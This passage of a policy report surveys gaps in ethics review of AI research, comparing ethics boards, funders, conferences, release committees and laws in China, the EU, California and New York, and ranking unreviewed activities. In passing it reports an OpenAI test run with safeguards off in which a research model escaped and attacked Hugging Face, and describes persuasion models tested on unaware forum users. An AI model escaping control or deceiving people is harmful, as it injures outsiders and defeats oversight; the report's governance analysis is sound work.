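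| Conference | A submitted paper or talk | After the experiments | Harm to participants and society, including misuse | Volunteers from the same field | Can refuse only the paper or talk | High at ICLR, low elsewhere |
| Release committee | A planned launch | After training, before launch | Severe, large-scale harm | Company staff | Usually advises management | Safety reports, which the company may redact |
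| Law: China | Research with ethical risks | Before the work | Harm to people, society and public order | The institution's own committee, then outside experts for listed projects | Binding | No published decisions |
| Law: EU | Mostly a product's release or use | Mostly at release | Harm to health, safety and rights | Public authorities | Can refuse some real-world tests and order models off the market | Model reports go to the AI Office |
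| Law: California and New York | A large developer's frontier model | Mostly at release, plus quarterly reports | Catastrophic harm | Public authorities | Fines, but no approval needed | Public frameworks, confidential summaries |

None of these reviewers steps in early, considers a broad range of harms, is independent and has the power to stop the work. Stanford's panel comes close, but it covers only researchers seeking its funding. China's expert panels also come close, but outsiders cannot see how they decide. Elsewhere, the reviewers who know most about a project tend to be the least independent. For example, members of a release committee see test results that the public never sees, but they work for the company. Conference reviewers have nothing to gain from the project, but they see only what the researchers submit.

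All the reviewers rely heavily on what researchers say about their own work. Researchers in Zurich and in China decide themselves whether their work needs review, authors fill in the NeurIPS checklist, and OpenAI rates its own models. This works when researchers already suspect a problem, but the Minnesota team did not suspect one.

Approval by one body can also reassure others more than it should. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a study of ethics committees by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, mentions two projects that used facial recognition, one to infer people's sexual orientation and one to recognize Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China. Both passed ethics review because using pictures collected from the web did not count as research on human subjects. Neither committee considered the danger to gay people or Uyghurs, though someone who read that the projects had passed might assume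 otherwise.

### The test for a gap

An activity counts as a gap here if it begins without review by someone outside the team who has the power to stop it. Review inside a company counts as partial coverage, because the company's managers can always halt a project but also have an interest in its success.

The test is strict enough that the Zurich experiment fails it even though a committee read the plan, because the committee could only give advice. But the test measures only whether a review exists, not how good it is, and most work in the gaps is harmless.

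| Activity | Ethics board | Funder | Conference | Release committee | Law | Gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company experiments on users | Not required in the US without federal money, except for drugs and devices | No grant | Only if the company publishes | Rarely in scope | China: approval if there are ethical risks. EU: approval for some high-risk tests | US: yes. EU: partly |
| Datasets built outside universities | Not if the data are public | Only with a grant | Often after release | Not for data alone | China: approval if there are ethical risks | Yes, outside China |
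| Preprints | Covers the study, not the posting | Covers the study, not the posting | Later or never | Some companies check papers | Rarely | Yes, unless an employer checks |
| Talks | Covers the study, not the talk | Covers the study, not the talk | Organizers can refuse, but may not check for harm | Rarely | A court, if someone sues | Partly |
| Tests with safeguards off | No | No grant | After the test | Not clearly | China: approval if there are ethical risks. California: incident reports | US and EU: yes |
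| Training and internal use of unreleased models | Only if private data or participants are involved | No grant | No | Partly, under company rules | China: approval if there are ethical risks. California: risk summaries | US and EU: company review at most |
| Open-weight releases | No | Some ask about misuse | Often after release | Yes, at companies that have one | No approval needed in the EU or US | Yes, for universities and small companies |
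| Independent researchers' agents | Usually no board to ask | Only with a grant | Only if there is a paper | No | China: a service center, if there are ethical risks | Yes, outside China |

The Chinese entries describe the written rules, which apply only if someone decides that a project carries ethical risks. Few of the companies in the 2024 survey had a committee to ask.

Academic journals could do more to close the gap in ethics review of company experiments. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that journals routinely waive ethics-board approval for research by companies, and that its authors could not find out why. A company can then publish an experiment that independent scientists could not ethically repeat to check the result.

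The lack of a review board can also prevent useful research. Three experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said the absence of formal ethics review at companies and nonprofits makes it harder to study people, especially in high-risk work. One of them, a policy manager at a nonprofit, funds student fellowships at universities, which have boards. Careful organizations may therefore avoid research that less careful ones do without review.

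An employer's check of a preprint may protect the employer more than the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a 2020 Google policy that sent papers on sensitive topics to the company's legal, policy and public relations teams. In at least three reported cases, the company told researchers to adopt a more positive tone or remove references to its products.

US state laws directly address how companies use their own AI models internally, but leave much to the companies' judgment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill. Both state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. It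 could assess a model in January, fine-tune it daily through February and have a much more capable one by March, without making any single change it considers big enough to disclose.

Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers a company's everyday use of its own AI system. But the company must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it puts that model on the market. Until then, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's procedures.

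The federal bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But they would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have few clues if the company used the model only internally. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register every two years, though they do not have to list their internal models.

China's 2026 measures, as translated by Geopolitechs, require researchers with no institution to take any project that needs review to a qualified service center. In most other countries, such researchers may have nowhere to get a review. Even some of the security researchers who spoke to Sri Ramulu and colleagues had no access to a review board.

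According to *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025), Austria strictly regulates the ethics of biomedical research but has no such law for social science. Access to an ethics committee can vary between departments of the same university. Grohmann heads the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research institution. The committee accepts applications from outside researchers who have no committee of their own. This helps researchers who want a review, but those who don't want one don't have to apply.

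### A persuasion model from scraping to release

Suppose a start-up in the United States has five employees, a private investor and no federal money. It copies public posts from a debate forum and fine-tunes an open-weight model on the most convincing ones. It then runs a red-team exercise to test how extreme the model's tactics for changing someone's mind can get, presents the results at a hacker conference and publishes the fine-tuned weights online.

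Nobody outside the team has to review the scraping. The Common Rule does not apply to privately funded work, and even a university board would probably treat open posts as public. The forum's operators may forbid scraping, but they can act only if they notice it.

The training needs no approval either, because the model is far below the computing thresholds in the state laws and the start-up has no release committee. The developer of the original open-weight model cannot see what others do with it.

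Who reviews the red-team exercise depends on whom the model tries to persuade. If the start-up tests the model on its own employees, nobody has to approve the exercise. If it recruits volunteers, it can still go ahead without review, although a university would send the same plan to its ethics board. The start-up could also test the model on the forum's users without telling them. That would repeat the Zurich experiment with even less review, and the platform could ban the accounts only after they had deceived people.

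The conference's selection board is the first outside body to consider the project. It can refuse the talk, but by then the data, the model and the tests already exist. The board would not learn much by asking about disclosure, because disclosure is designed for flaws in a product, and there is no manufacturer to warn when a model is dangerous because it persuades people well.

Finally, the start-up uploads the weights. The hosting site may remove them if someone complains, but other people may already have copies. During the whole project, an outsider with the power to refuse anything has reviewed the work only once, and could have stopped only the talk.

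Different funding or a different country would change this considerably:

- **A Stanford HAI grant.** A panel would ask about harm to society before the scraping began, and the team would get no money until it had answered.
- **A US federal grant.** An ethics board would review the tests on volunteers or forum users, but should not weigh the later use of the model for propaganda.
- **China.** The team would need approval from a committee or service center before starting. It would probably also need an expert panel, because models that can shape public opinion are on the list in Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*.
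- **The European Union.** Data-protection law would restrict the scraping. Once the high-risk rules apply, the team would need an authority's approval to test a model on real users if it was meant to influence their votes.

### Which gaps matter most

This ranking is based on how bad the worst plausible outcome is and how many people it could affect. It is a judgment, and the order of the top three is the most open to dispute.

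1. **Tests with safeguards off.** Companies run these tests on their most capable models and remove protections to do so. OpenAI's July tests harmed outsiders who did not know that a test was under way. Only a few companies can run tests like these, so this gap should also be among the easiest to close.
2. **Training and internal use of unreleased models.** Kwon and Casper point out that internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access, such as permission to change code or start training runs. Companies also use them to build the next generation of models. This gap ranks below the tests because OpenAI has begun to require safety reviews and state law at least demands reports.
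3. **Open-weight releases.** Nobody can recall published weights, and any university or start-up can publish them. Most such models are harmless. This gap would move to the top if open models became as good at hacking as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI expects to happen soon.
4. **Company experiments on users.** One test can reach hundreds of thousands of people, and companies run them all the time. The harm to each person is usually slight, but tests that target people's moods or political views are more serious.
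5. **Datasets built outside universities.** The harm to a person whose abuse or medical history is in a dataset can be grave, and copies spread quickly. But checking images against hash lists would catch some of the worst material without any committee.
6. **Independent researchers' agents.** The known harm so far is small, such as unwanted email. It could grow quickly as agents become cheaper and more capable, and nobody has a list of who is running them.
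7. **Preprints and talks.** A paper can teach people how to carry out an attack. But requiring approval for every paper would delay a huge amount of harmless work, and privately warning those who can fix a flaw already removes much of the danger.

### Better review at universities

The Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations are the most detailed plan for existing ethics committees, which would review risky AI projects several times. Researchers would assess a project's wider effects while designing it, and the committee would review it during development and again before publication. Two or three years later, the committee would follow up on a sample of projects. Repeated review would help in a case like Zurich's, where the method changed after the review. But committee members, who are often unpaid, would have to spend several times as many hours on reviews.

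The institute also wants researchers to write a statement on their project's likely effects on society. Participants in its workshops disagreed about whether a committee should be able to reject a project over its statement. Some did not want committees to police harms that had not happened, and preferred to require a statement without judging its content. Others expected the statements to reveal some projects that were clearly too dangerous. The contrast between the British nanoscience trial and Stanford's panel suggests that a statement does little unless someone responds to it.

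An easier option is for each institution to keep a list of datasets that its researchers should not use. Duke University withdrew a set of video recordings of people on its campus over ethical concerns, but computer vision researchers went on using copies.

The University of Oxford has started to revise its ethics review system. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 workshop where researchers and committee members discussed what was going wrong. They thought that the existing principles still worked for AI but that committees needed to respond faster and know more about the technology. Oxford has since begun to set up a register of AI studies and a panel of AI specialists to advise its committees. It is also examining whether a "rolling review" would suit projects that change a lot as they progress.

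Participants in Oxford's workshop found it harder to decide how to handle effects on society and the environment, and suggested that funders and data access committees might be better placed to judge them. Gold (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, would have ethics committees judge at least the environmental effects, and proposes criteria for reviewing research that uses a great deal of computing power, even if it involves no people. Oxford's caution seems justified for now, because the participants could not say how a committee should compare the energy used for cancer research with the energy used for an art project, and there is no guidance on it.

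None of these changes would reach a start-up or an independent researcher. They would mainly improve reviews that already take place.

### Independent review for companies

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked companies to publish their criteria for ethics review, report how many projects they had approved, changed or rejected, and put outsiders on their review boards. In 2022 it could not find an AI company that had published its criteria or included outside experts on its research-ethics board. The best example it found was DeepMind, which had consulted more than 30 outside experts about releasing AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

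Other proposals would give outsiders a larger role. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* considers a board that could advise a company's directors, oversee model releases and publications, and support risk assessments. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) goes further and argues for a veto, modeled partly on university ethics boards' power to stop a study before it starts. It also warns that university boards vary in quality and can be captured by their institutions. A company board would face the same risk of capture if the company chose and paid its members.

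The best-known recent proposal in the United States would probably have missed the July attack on Hugging Face. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded body under government supervision. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. But the research model that carried out most of the attack was never meant for release, so its developer would have had no reason to submit it.

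A rule that covers internal experiments needs a trigger other than a launch. Kwon and Casper compare two options. The first is what a model does, for example whether it has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. This trigger would have covered the July test, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. The second is something measurable, such as how much computing power a company uses to run a model. This would be harder to evade, but it might miss dangerous tests that use little computing power, and it might also cover large, harmless ones. The first trigger seems better for tests with safeguards off, because a company almost certainly knows when it has switched off its filters.

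Companies object that outside reviewers could leak their secrets. Kwon and Casper reply that other industries have solved this problem. In the United States, nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must send the authorities detailed plans before starting a trial. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also cites a proposal to learn from nuclear research and work on dangerous pathogens when deciding who should approve internal uses of AI.

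Competition is a harder problem for any voluntary board. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because, its chief scientist told reporters in remarks quoted by Just Security, unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It did so despite having stronger outside governance than most AI companies. Directors appointed by its trust now hold a majority on its board, according to Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*. A review that all leading developers had to undergo would reduce this pressure, at least within one country.

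Insurers might also help. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risks because no trusted third party evaluates the models. If independent evaluation became normal, a company that refused it might struggle to get insurance. But the article is about models that companies want to deploy, so insurers would also need to ask about internal tests.

### Incident reports

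Reporting is easier to introduce than prior approval, and some laws already require it. The California and New York laws shorten their usual reporting deadlines to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice calls for reports of serious incidents even if the company never releases the model.

A report comes too late to protect the people already affected, but it can prompt a review before the next experiment. If OpenAI had been required to report escapes to a single outside body, that body might have connected the warnings that different OpenAI teams saw before the July attack.

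Kwon and Casper caution that incident reports give regulators information about failures but very little about normal operations. The reports also depend on companies noticing and admitting what went wrong, so employees who speak up need protection. California's law protects staff who work on critical safety risks, while New York's has no equivalent provision.

### The case against more review

Many complaints about ethics review come from researchers who have been through it, and the most common is delay. Security researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that boards slowed their projects and often lacked the expertise to advise on technical designs. Participants at Oxford's workshop worried that the best AI technique for a study could change between approval and the start of work. They also feared that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk, even one that used a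 model only to turn its findings into art.

The usual response is to match the review to the risk. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose this for AI in healthcare, with the level of oversight depending on a project's stage of development and its possible effect on people. Oxford's workshop recommended identifying which types of AI research are high-risk and updating the criteria regularly. Matching review to risk should reduce delays for routine studies, but someone still has to classify the projects, and a mistake could let a dangerous one through.

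Another complaint, which Grohmann says social scientists have made for decades, is that compulsory review replaces real ethical thought with a "tick box exercise". Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) lists a "false sense of security" among the possible side effects of its own recommendations. This happened in the Minnesota case, where the conference was reassured by a board that had not assessed the study.

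The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that committees guide researchers throughout a project instead of policing them at the start. Grohmann has built an AI tool that reads a research proposal and, within about a minute, returns a list of ethical problems and a risk score from 1 to 5. It is meant to help researchers prepare for a committee, not to replace one. It could save committees time, but researchers could paste its suggestions into a form without thinking about them.

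Social scientists also complain of "ethics creep", the spread of rules designed for medical experiments into fields where they fit badly. For example, an anthropologist who lives with a community for a year cannot list every conversation in advance. In AI, the greater worry is that a mandate as broad as China's category of public order lets a committee block research it dislikes. One way to limit this would be to let committees veto research only for severe and fairly direct harm, such as an agent attacking other people's computers, and only advise on more distant effects.

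Critics also say there is little evidence that ethics review prevents harm, which is the hardest objection to answer. The studies of Stanford's panel and of ICLR's flags measured whether researchers changed their projects, not whether anyone was better off. Grohmann cites research showing that ethics training in social science can measurably improve participants' welfare, but this is evidence about training rather than review. Harm that a review prevents is also hard to count, because teams that drop a dangerous plan seldom publish about it.

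Some of the proposed reforms could produce better evidence. Oxford's workshop recommended both trying and evaluating rolling review, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed follow-up after two or three years would show whether committees had worried about the right things. Until then, the weak evidence is a good reason to keep review light for surveys and other low-risk studies, but not to skip review of tests run with safeguards off, since one such test has already led to a break-in at another company.
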